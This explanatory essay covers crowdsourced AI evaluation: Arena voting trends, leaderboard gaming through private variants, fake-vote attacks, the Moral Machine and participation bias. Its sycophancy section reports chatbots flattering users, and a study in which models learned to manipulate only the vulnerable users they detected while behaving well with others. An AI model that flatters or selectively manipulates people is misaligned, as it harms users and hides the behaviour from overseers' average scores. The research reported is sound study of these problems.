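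*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only pairs of models that had not changed, such as dated versions that a company promises not to update. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that met often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

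Individual voters became harsher, so the arrival of stricter new voters doesn't explain the whole rise. The language, topic and difficulty of the questions don't fully explain it either, as far as the researchers could measure them. Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as they got used to better models. The researchers identified voters by internet address, which can cover several people. They also had no access to the text of the questions, so harder questions could still account for some of the change.

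People's preferences between models hardly changed. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat, even as voters rejected both answers more often. Developers can therefore combine votes from different years more safely when the votes compare two answers than when they judge whether an answer is acceptable. To measure how voters' standards for acceptable answers change, developers could keep showing them answers from some old, unchanged models. When Chen and colleagues corrected each model's results using votes on other models, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

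### Length, style and a model tuned for votes

Voters tend to prefer longer answers. In August 2024 Arena's researchers added differences in length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, to the Bradley–Terry formula. This let them estimate how a model would score if its answers matched its rival's in length and formatting. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers dropped in the ranking, and some larger models rose.

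The correction for length can't separate padding from substance. If a longer answer wins because it includes a useful warning, the formula attributes part of the win to length. A controlled test would show voters short and long versions of an answer with the same content.

In April 2025 Meta entered an unreleased version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which reached second place on Arena's leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then tested the public version, which ranked around 32nd. The two versions may have differed in several ways, but the gap shows how much a developer can raise a model's rank by tuning it for these voters.

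### The dispute over private testing

Developers can also test unreleased models on Arena under false names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4. They argue that testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates the result, partly through luck. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

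*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of how much scores vary when a company enters a model more than once. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. They did, but a company can exploit luck within the margin of error by entering many copies.

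The two sides disagree more about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected in its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depended on how much the simulated variants differed in quality, which the researchers had chosen. Arena simulated identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

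A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about six points. The luckiest of 50 identical entries should score a little over two standard errors too high, which is about 14 points, or 12 if a third of the votes are ties. But even 11 points would have moved a model from seventh place to third in the November 2026 ranking.

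Arena replies that this luck fades as new votes arrive, and that a benchmark is meant to help developers find better variants. The second point holds only if the variant is better for users in general, not just better at winning Arena votes. Willison criticised Arena's first responses for avoiding the issue of companies hiding their weaker results.

Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data. Arena objected to their figure of 8.9% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Most of the gap arises because the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding models whose weights anyone can download brings the researchers' total to 38.6%.

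Arena's data can be valuable for training. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's training mix from none to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Gains on other tasks were limited, which suggests that the data mainly taught the model to answer the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask. ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so Arena is right that the result does not measure a gain in its public ranking.

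The leaderboard policy LMArena (2025) published in May adopted some of the critics' proposals. It allows any developer to test several variants, subject to capacity. If a developer tests more than ten at once, Arena marks the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. Arena also promised to list retired models and to publish all the votes behind the ranking. It did not agree to publish the scores of every private variant, which was the critics' main demand.

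### Fake votes and defences

Someone who wants to promote a model has to recognise it despite its anonymous label. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model identifies itself, so asking for its name doesn't work. In early 2025 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, working with Arena's developers, showed that a simple classifier could identify the model from its answer with more than 95% accuracy. In an offline simulation of the site, about a thousand targeted votes were enough to change the ranking. A thousand votes would be under 4% of those cast on September's top model.

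An attacker can also use battles in which the chosen model doesn't appear. Because the formula links all the scores, a vote against a rival in any battle lowers that rival's score. Rui Min and colleagues found in the same month that using every battle this way could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. Both groups used simulations or past votes, so their figures show how sensitive the ranking is, not how often anyone has manipulated it.

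LMArena's defences include limits on daily votes from one internet address, checks for automated visitors on every chat and vote, and software that looks for suspicious voting patterns. LMArena also delays publishing results so that staff can deal with problems. These measures make an attack harder but don't rule it out, because an attacker can still hire people or use many addresses. They also do little about careless voters, because the checks for automated visitors don't screen out real people.

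### Volunteers, credits and recruited samples

Other projects have asked volunteers to write or rate answers for use in training. OpenAssistant gave its volunteers points and a public leaderboard. They wrote and rated about 161,000 messages in 35 languages, but roughly seven in ten were in English or Spanish. Aya, a project led by Cohere's research lab, also ranked contributors publicly. About 3,000 people from 119 countries wrote or corrected some 204,000 pairs of requests and answers in 65 languages. Aya recruited through networks of speakers, which may explain its wider spread of languages better than any game feature.

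A small language can also have its own arena. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a community effort in which Basque speakers compared 18 small models and a larger one. An international ranking would contain too few Basque votes to tell these models apart.

Some services reward votes with credits. AI Horde, a volunteer network that generates images, gives "kudos" to people who rate images, which move their own requests up the queue. Midjourney, an image-generation company, has given free computing time to each day's most active raters. Rewarding only the most active raters encourages people to click as fast as possible. A fixed credit for each vote is safer, but it still rewards careless and careful votes equally.

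The voting site Yupp, launched in 2025, gave people credits for comparing chatbots' answers. They could spend the credits on more AI use or exchange them for cash. Yupp closed in 2026, less than a year after launch. One company's failure isn't enough to tell whether payment made the votes less reliable, but Arena attracted far more people by offering only free access.

Researchers who want to know what a population prefers recruit participants instead of relying on whoever visits a site. PRISM, which Yeh and colleagues describe as an attempt to diversify preference data, collected the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries. Its organisers paid participants, asked about their backgrounds and linked those answers to their ratings. Researchers can therefore see who disagreed, which they cannot do with anonymous votes on Arena.

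Community Alignment, a project led by researchers at Meta, began with a study of 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The project then released almost 200,000 comparisons. The researchers found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models, which limits what any vote can reveal. For example, if both answers to a question about caring for an elderly parent put the child's independence first, someone who puts family duty first can't express that preference by voting. The researchers got more useful data by deliberately generating answers that reflected different values.

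| Project | People | How they joined | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Over 10 million visitors a month | By visiting the site | Free use of models |
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,000 | By volunteering online | Points and a leaderboard |
| Aya | About 3,000 | Through language communities | Public ranking |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Recruited by researchers | Payment |
| Community Alignment | 15,000 in the first study | Representative samples | Payment |

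The recruited samples are clearly better for covering a wide range of views. Adding more volunteers does not fix a skew like OpenAssistant's towards young men, and reweighting can correct only for traits the organiser has recorded.

It is less clear whether volunteers or a recruited sample produce better reward models, because nobody appears to have compared the two on the same questions and answers. In 2024 Nvidia's researchers trained the same language model as a reward model on different datasets. About 10,000 pairs of answers, each rated by several paid annotators, gave better results than OpenAssistant's volunteer data. They also gave better results than a much larger set from other paid workers, so careful checking probably mattered more than payment.

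Volunteers can still supply useful preferences when they judge something they want. Pick-a-Pic, a free image-generation site, recorded which of two images users preferred for their own requests. A reward model trained on these choices predicted other choices correctly 70.5% of the time, slightly better than human experts asked to guess them. But picking a preferred picture is much easier than judging medical or financial advice, where an appealing answer can be wrong.

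### Why pleasing a voter differs from serving one

A vote records how an answer seems to people when they read it. They may not learn whether it helped until they have followed the advice. A model trained to win votes can therefore succeed by flattering people or agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy.

The habit of agreeing with users begins in the preference data. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that agreement with the user's stated beliefs was among the strongest predictors of which of two answers people chose. People also valued truthfulness, but they sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a mistake to one that corrected it. A reward model trained on such choices will give somewhat higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

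In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the other rewards that limited flattery. Before the release, trials with a small share of users had looked positive, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the case does not isolate the effect of the ratings, but it does show that users' approval in the trials failed to reveal the problem.

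In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested whether the answers people approve of are the ones that benefit them. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants read or received a chatbot's advice about a personal conflict. In one experiment, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Flattering replies made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But people rated these replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again, so the flattering model would probably have won a vote on Arena.

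A model can also learn to flatter only the people who are susceptible to flattery. In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users, only 2% of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. Real users may react differently, but an average score would hardly reveal this problem, because 98% of the votes would come from people the model had treated properly.

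Voting sites are especially likely to reward flattery because the person who asks the question also judges the answer. A game could have the answer judged by a different player, who has no stake in hearing that the asker is right. This would work for a question about a quarrel with a friend, but it would lose information when the answer depends on the asker's tastes. Players could also check factual claims before anyone votes on tone.

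Asking people again after they have acted on the advice would come closer to measuring benefit. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tried a substitute by having simulated users rate a model's advice only after seeing how their decision would turn out. Models trained on these later ratings helped real people reach their goals more often than models trained on immediate ones. Follow-up ratings would be harder to collect on a public site, because most visitors leave after one conversation and those who return may be those with the strongest feelings about the result.

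## Moral-dilemma platforms

The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the MIT Media Lab opened in June 2016, asks visitors to imagine a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and decide which of two groups of strangers it should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) reports that more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million of these decisions. The decisions are about strangers, whereas people who ask a chatbot for advice have a stake in the answer, which is one reason Arena's votes can reward flattery.

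"The Moral Machine Experiment" calls its site a "serious game", although players earn no points. After 13 dilemmas, players see which characters they spared and sacrificed most often and how their priorities compare with other people's, and they can share the results with friends. This was enough for the site to spread around the world. Players aren't rewarded for matching a partner's answers, so they have no reason to hide a minority view.

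### How the site builds a dilemma

In every dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill the other. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a baby in a stroller, doctors, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The site varies nine attributes, six of which concern the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. A session has two dilemmas about each of these six and one that is completely random.

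For an age dilemma, the program picks a group size, such as three, and draws that many pairs of characters. The pairs might be a boy and a man, a woman and an elderly woman, and a girl and an elderly woman. The younger member of each pair joins one group and the older member joins the other, so the groups have the same size and mix of genders. For a dilemma about numbers, the program makes two identical groups and adds characters to one.

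The program then sets the other three attributes at random. It chooses which group will die if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal. These settings multiply the number of possible dilemmas by 18, to about 26 million. Because the attributes vary separately, researchers can estimate the effect of each one, but doing so takes far more answers than an ordinary survey collects.

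### How choices become effects

Awad and colleagues calculated how much changing each attribute affects a group's chance of being spared, averaged over everything else that varies. Statisticians call this the average marginal component effect. The table shows invented results for 2,000 age dilemmas.

| Group that survives if the car stays on course | Choices to spare the younger group | Choices to spare the older group |
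|---|---|---|
| Younger | 775 | 225 |
| Older | 715 | 285 |

Players spare the younger group 1,490 times (74.5%) and the older group 510 times (25.5%), so the effect of age is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49. They let the car stay on course 775 + 285 = 1,060 times (53%) and make it swerve 47% of the time, so the effect of staying on course is 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06. Both match the effects that Awad and colleagues found.

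An effect of 0.49 could arise if every player spared the young about three times in four, or if half the players always spared the young and the other half ignored age, so it does not show how many people hold a view.

The size of an effect also depends on the design of the dilemmas. The published results come from dilemmas that set men against women and young against old, never men against men. Awad and colleagues expect that giving equal weight to dilemmas with similar groups on both sides would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species. They expect the effects of staying on course, being a pedestrian and crossing legally to grow.

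### What players chose

Players most strongly preferred to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They moderately preferred to spare pedestrians who crossed legally. They also tended to spare women over men, fit people over large people, and executives over homeless people. They slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving. In the completely random dilemmas, a girl's chance of being spared was 15 percentage points higher than an adult's, and a cat's was 16 points lower. Players spared criminals less often than they spared dogs.

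Almost 493,000 players also answered questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics changed any of the nine effects by as much as 0.1, and none reversed a preference.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues found three clusters among the 130 countries with at least 100 players. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and its players had a weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster covers Latin America, France and some French-influenced territories. Its players favoured women and fit people more strongly, and had a weaker preference for people over pets. The researchers put all nine effects on a common scale before forming the clusters, so a small difference in a weak preference could count as much as a large difference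 in a strong one.

Some of the differences match conditions in the countries. Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and players from more unequal countries distinguished more between rich and poor characters. Awad and colleagues see these patterns as a sign that the data are reliable, even though the players were self-selected.

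The sample is still skewed. About 70% of the players were men, and most were college-educated and in their 20s or 30s. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the population's age, gender, income and education, only the preference for sparing pedestrians changed much. Reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who play such games and people who don't. Awad and colleagues advise policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what society wants.

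### Did players want age to count?

Moral Machine players could not say that the car should treat everyone equally. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people from roughly representative samples in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned some people to a forced choice, such as whether a car should kill men to save women or the reverse. These people answered much as the Moral Machine players had. The others could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally.

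When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% of participants saved women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. About 80% chose to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer. Bigman and Gray also point out that forcing people to choose between Black and white pedestrians might reveal a racial bias, but would not show that people wanted racist cars.

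In a published reply, Awad and colleagues object to the wording. The first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. It could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, and support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. Part of that fall may be due to the different participants, who came from Mechanical Turk. Even so, 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status, so the wording alone does not explain the preference for equality.

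Awad and colleagues also had better evidence from sliders that players could set for each attribute after the 13 dilemmas, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The settings of 585,531 players confirmed the preferences for people, more lives, the young and those who crossed legally. The most common setting for gender, fitness, passengers and staying on course was equal treatment. This was also the most common setting for social status, although players had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas. The sliders started at positions estimated from each player's own choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices.

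The reply also argues that players who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, and that the effect would have disappeared if millions had done so. But it would have disappeared only if nearly all players had. As the example above shows, about half the players could have ignored age and still left an effect of 0.49. An organiser who wants to know whether a feature should count needs to ask players directly, just as Arena needs a button for "both are bad".

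### Certain deaths and perfect recognition

The Moral Machine's scenarios leave no uncertainty about who everyone is or who will die. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed to keep the project manageable. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) had people program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but the choice depended on the risk of injury to those involved. Votes about certain death are therefore a poor guide to ordinary driving, which mostly involves dividing small risks, for example by giving a cyclist more room.

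Awad and colleagues argue that society should agree on rules for such crashes in advance, however rare they are. That is a good reason to have rules, but it doesn't show that votes on simplified cases are the best way to choose them. According to *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgement in realistic traffic simulations, some researchers would combine the public's intuitions with expert judgement.

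### How often people change their answers

Players almost never see the same dilemma twice, so the Moral Machine can't show whether they would answer it the same way again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* with another life-and-death choice: which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated six such choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of the information.

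In the larger of the two studies, with 52 people, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on easy choices and 86–88% of the time on three hard ones. Only five people never changed an answer. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, two of their answers to the same question will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

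Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency. On one of the hard choices, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they gave a different answer from their usual one and 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual answer. They were least consistent when their other choices implied that the two patients had almost equal claims. Boerstler and colleagues also cite an earlier study of trolley-type dilemmas, about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8–20% of participants changed their answers.

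In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the kidney test with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the choice. The researchers trained a small model to predict each person's choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Its predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse as people answered more questions after training.

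Some participants seemed to settle on fewer factors over time, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each factor. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer should follow a change of mind that comes from reflection, but not one that comes from tiredness. A developer can't tell the two apart from a record of choices, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

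The way researchers ask a question can also change the answer. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies with 719 people in which the act people judged more moral could depend on how they were asked, even when the methods should have been equivalent. In a survey of millions, this is a bigger problem than individual inconsistency, because a bias in wording that every player sees will not average out. Random changes of mind, like random votes on Arena, make an effect look smaller but rarely reverse it.

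### Letting the votes steer a machine

The Moral Machine's creators wanted to find out what people think. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), a group that included some of those creators, proposed using the votes to make decisions in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They argue that philosophers have no agreed ground truth to give a machine, but that society's combined opinion can serve as an approximation. Their method has four steps:

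1. Collect choices between pairs of outcomes. They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 Moral Machine players.
2. Learn a model of each voter, which scores an outcome by adding up weights for its features, such as the number and age of the survivors.
3. Average the voters' weights to make one model of society.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, choose the outcome to which this model gives the highest score.

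In the second step, the chance that a voter prefers outcome A to outcome B is

P(A over B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of one gives 84%.

Suppose the car can save either three elderly people or two children. Dana gives 0.5 points for each life and another 0.8 points if the survivors are young. Dana's score is 1.5 for saving the elderly people and 1.8 for saving the children, so the model predicts that Dana would save the children 62% of the time. Eli gives 0.9 points for each life and nothing for youth, so Eli's scores are 2.7 for the elderly people and 1.8 for the children. Their average weights are 0.7 for each life and 0.4 for youth. With these weights, the elderly people score 2.1 and the children 1.8, so the car saves the elderly people.

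Different ways of counting votes can produce different winners. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, with this kind of model, the outcome with the highest score wins or ties for first under every voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, so the car doesn't have to simulate an election or choose between voting rules. However, the proof applies to votes generated by the averaged model, which has already combined the voters' differing preferences. It does not show that the original voters would have chosen the same outcome.

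The individual models are also likely to be rough. Noothigattu and colleagues recommend a few dozen choices per voter, but their data contain only 14 on average, and each model has to account for 20 characters as well as other features of the dilemmas. Inconsistent answers make such a small sample even less reliable. Voters could also cheat. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which extends the theory, leaves for future work how to stop them from gaining by lying about their preferences or voting several times.

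Averaging can also leave a minority with little influence. Suppose 70% of voters care only about the number of lives, 30% care only about age, and both features are on the same scale. The averaged weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so when the groups disagree, the minority's choice wins only if the difference in age is more than 2⅓ times the difference in numbers. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) criticises this way of combining votes.

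Even a unanimous vote would not prove that a choice is right. Supporters of voting are right that combining many people's views cancels out individual moral mistakes, but it keeps the mistakes that most people share, as it does with volunteers' labels. The preference for executives over homeless people may be such a mistake.

The share of people who prefer an option doesn't measure how much more benefit it brings. Noothigattu and colleagues make this criticism of a project that surveyed 289 Mechanical Turk workers and used their preferences to break ties when matching kidneys to patients. If 90% of people would give a kidney to a younger patient over an older one, saving the younger patient isn't necessarily nine times as valuable.

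### The German rule

In 2017, an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry wrote rules for automated cars. According to Awad and colleagues, rule 7 puts human life above animal life, which matches the players' preferences. Rule 9 forbids any choice based on personal features such as age, which contradicts one of the players' strongest preferences. The same rule leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

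Awad and colleagues warn that a government that refuses to give children priority will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child in such a dilemma, though they don't say that governments should follow the players. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants, however, wanted cars to ignore personal features, so the German rule may be more popular than the Moral Machine's results suggest.

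A voting system could also comply with the ban on discrimination. Noothigattu and colleagues intend theirs only for cases that the law does not settle. An engineer could remove age, gender, fitness and status from the model and let votes decide only what the ban leaves open, such as how much the number of lives should count. This use of votes is more defensible than letting them override the ban.

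### Testing language models

Researchers now put the same dilemmas to language models. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the approach of describing the dilemmas in words, asking a model to choose, and comparing its preferences with those of the human players. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) extended the comparison to dozens of models. Larger models' preferences tended to be closer to people's, but newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones.

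*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap between models' judgments and people's shrinks with model size according to a power law, so each tenfold increase in size reduces the gap by about the same proportion. In 2024, Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested 19 models on dilemmas in more than 100 languages and found that agreement with people varied considerably between languages.

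These tests measure how closely a model resembles the players, not how good its judgement is. Human players spared the young about three times in four. A model that always spared the young would side with the majority every time, but its effect for age would be 1, far from the players' 0.49. A model could match the players by sparing the old in a random quarter of cases, but that would be a strange way for a car to choose whom to spare. Copying the human split is more useful for predicting how people will vote than for making a decision.

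Matching the players' choices more closely can even be a fault. A model that treats executives and homeless people equally departs from those choices but comes closer to what the players said they wanted when they set the sliders. Larger models may also have been trained on more text about the Moral Machine, so their answers could partly come from the published results.

Researchers have gone on to train models on people's answers, on a small scale. Noothigattu and colleagues' system learned from the Moral Machine's votes. Keswani and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of their participants' choices about who should get a kidney. GPT-2 predicted individuals' other choices less accurately than small models trained on each person separately, because a single model can't match the choices of people who disagree. These are research models, and neither is used to drive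 cars or allocate kidneys. Training a chatbot on the Moral Machine's raw votes would also teach it to value executives above homeless people.

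## Surveys and logs of who takes part

The Moral Machine was open to anyone with an internet connection, but most of its players were young, college-educated men. Other volunteer projects also attract unrepresentative participants, and a small share of them do most of the work. A game's logs show how much each player did, but an organiser has to ask players who they are and why they joined.

### A few people do most of the work

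Sauermann and Franzoni, in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, analysed the first 180 days of seven Zooniverse projects that started in 2010. The projects attracted 100,386 people. The most active 10% made between 71% and 88% of each project's classifications, with an average of 79%. About 73% of people never returned after their first day, and they did 15% of the work.

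The top contributors did more mostly because they worked for longer. They also took 14% less time per classification than other people, but they usually had no such advantage on their first day, so it probably came from practice rather than natural talent. Even keen volunteers visited less often over time. Among people active on at least seven days, the average gap between visits grew from 5.2 days at the start to 8.3 days by the seventh visit.

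Work was even more concentrated in Fraxinus, a Facebook game in which players lined up fragments of DNA from the fungus that is killing Europe's ash trees. *Lessons from Fraxinus, a crowd-sourced citizen science game in genomics* (Rallapalli, Saunders and colleagues, 2015) reports that 25,614 people visited the game in 51 weeks. Only 7,357 of them answered any puzzles, and 49 people supplied half of the answers.

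Publicity brought new players to Fraxinus, but 62% of those who joined on the day of a press release played only on that day, and the number of empty answers also rose. Players did less per day as time went on, whether their scores were high or low. Those who joined in the first 30 days supplied 88% of all the answers. A developer who used the first month's results to predict a year's supply of data would greatly overestimate it.

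A game's design can make it less dependent on its most active players. In Phylo, the older game about aligning genetic sequences, the median player completed two tasks, and experts could collectively do up to 40% better than casual players. In Borderlands Science, the median was 12 tasks. Sarrazin-Gendron and colleagues tested how much the game relied on the most active 10% of players by removing all their work. The resulting alignment scored 14% worse than one made after removing the same amount of data at random. The top players' solutions were therefore more useful than average, but the project could have managed without them. Because the same amount of data was removed each time, the comparison doesn't show how much of the work these players did.

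Borderlands Science could use casual players' work because it required everyone to reach a target score, and because the researchers discarded about two-thirds of the solutions, keeping those that scored well and resembled other players' answers. But each solution contributed less: a few hundred Phylo puzzles can improve a small alignment, while Borderlands Science combined millions. This approach is practical for a game with 4 million players but not for one with 5,000.

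Difficulty also affects who stays. Delve's *When gamers become part of the AI supply chain* describes a study of Borderlands Science by Setareh Farajollahzadeh and Rob Glew, who found that targets that were too easy drove players away more than targets that were too hard. Players also lost interest if the puzzles did not get harder as they improved. A game designed around these findings will keep people who enjoy a challenge, which is useful for aligning DNA but could skew a survey of moral views.

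### Who plays and why

People who play video games are more varied than the college students who take part in most laboratory studies. In *From Players to Participants*, a 2026 review of games used to study the mind, Salouhou, Dubourg and colleagues report that the average American gamer is 35 and that 45% are female. Gamers are also spread around the world in much the same way as the general population.

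The people who choose to play a science game are less varied. Sea Hero Quest, a game that tests players' sense of direction, attracted more than 4 million people, but only a couple of African countries had enough players for the researchers to include. *The Ethics of Citizen Science and Knowledge Games* (Schrier, 2021) cites studies in which most citizen science participants were white, educated and from the middle or upper classes. Equipment requirements can also exclude people. Reverse the Odds, a game about bladder cancer, required an iPhone or iPad.

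*A Survey of Citizen Science Gaming Experiences* (Miller, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) reports responses from 185 players of nine science games. They were 18 to 78 years old, with an average age of 39.5, and 140 of them were Foldit players. When the Foldit players described what they liked best, 23% of their points concerned enjoyment of the game itself, 20% its educational value and 17% the chance to contribute to science. Players of the other games mentioned contributing to science most often (24%), followed by enjoyment (17%). The update players most wanted was more news from the scientists.

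The survey missed the many people who gave up early, because Foldit's developers put the invitation 16 levels into the tutorial, after one or two hours of play. Many respondents were beginners, and their motives may differ from those of the few people who do most of the work, so an organiser who wants to keep their 49 best players should interview those players.

### Arriving, staying and playing well

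Three kinds of skew can affect a game's data. The people who start playing may differ from the population, those who keep playing may differ from those who quit, and skilled players may influence the data more than unskilled ones. An organiser needs to measure each kind of skew separately.

Suppose 60% of the people who try a game are men, and that men give 30 answers each on average while women give 10. Men then supply 82% of the answers, a share the organiser could not work out from the sign-up list alone.

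Unequal effort also makes a large crowd less informative than its size suggests. A game about moral questions might have the same pattern of participation as Fraxinus, with 49 of 7,357 players giving half the answers. If each player's answers all reflect the same outlook and the organiser counts every answer equally, the result would be no more precise than a survey of about 200 people. Giving each person the same total weight would fix this, but the results would still exclude people who left before answering.

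Players' skill can affect the data even when the organiser isn't trying to measure it. Salouhou and colleagues describe a study of Tunnel Runner, a game that tests mental abilities. People who rarely played games did as well as frequent gamers on simple tests of reaction time. On harder tasks, such as responding correctly after a rule changed, the infrequent gamers' results were less precise and less valid. If the organiser removed the players with the noisiest results to improve the data, people who rarely play games would probably be removed first.

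A bias towards skilled players helps when the organiser wants players to find solutions or faults. It doesn't matter who designed a protein that folds or who found a password leak, so it does little harm if 49 people do half the work, as long as they don't all search in the same places.

The same bias does harm when players state their values. Someone who has played 5,000 rounds knows the game well but has no better claim than a newcomer to decide how a chatbot should discuss abortion. Frequent players may also have learned which answers score best.

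Who should take part therefore depends on what their judgements are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who judge a model's answers: extension, evidence and authority. If players extend the developer's own judgement, the developer needs people who apply its rules accurately. If their judgements are evidence about some fact, the developer needs people who are likely to be right. Representing the people affected is essential only when players have the authority to decide something.

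Filtering out inconsistent annotators can change the majority's judgement as well as reduce noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets of the kind used to train chatbots. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many inconsistent answers don't express a real preference, because people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked. If so, removing those answers is an improvement. But the inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction, so a developer should check whose views a filter removes before trusting the result.

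### Correcting a skewed crowd

If an organiser knows how the players differ from the population, it can give more weight to the groups that are underrepresented. Suppose two groups each make up half the population, but group A supplies 90% of a game's players and group B only 10%. An option has the support of 70% of the players in group A and 40% of those in group B. The raw result is

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%

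Each player's weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the players. Players in group A get a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and players in group B get 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. The corrected result is

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

The correction makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on a few players in group B. Statisticians estimate the loss with this formula, in which w is each player's weight:

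effective number of players = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

With 10,000 players, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares add up to about 27,800, so the effective sample size is about 3,600. The margin of error rises from about 0.9 percentage points to 1.6, a small increase compared with the 12-point error that weighting removes.

Unfortunately, the weights correct only for differences that the organiser has measured. Suppose just a fifth of each group likes this sort of game, and all the players come from that fifth. Among everyone else, only 30% support the option. True support in the population is then

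0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 30% = 35%

The weighted result is still 55%, and adding a million players would only make the organiser more confident in the wrong answer. Asking players whether they like games wouldn't help either, because weighting can't correct for a group with no members in the sample.

A random sample of 400 people from the population would reveal the problem, since its margin of error is about five points and it could easily detect a gap of 20. The organiser could then use the game for questions on which the players and the sample agree, and the sample for the rest.

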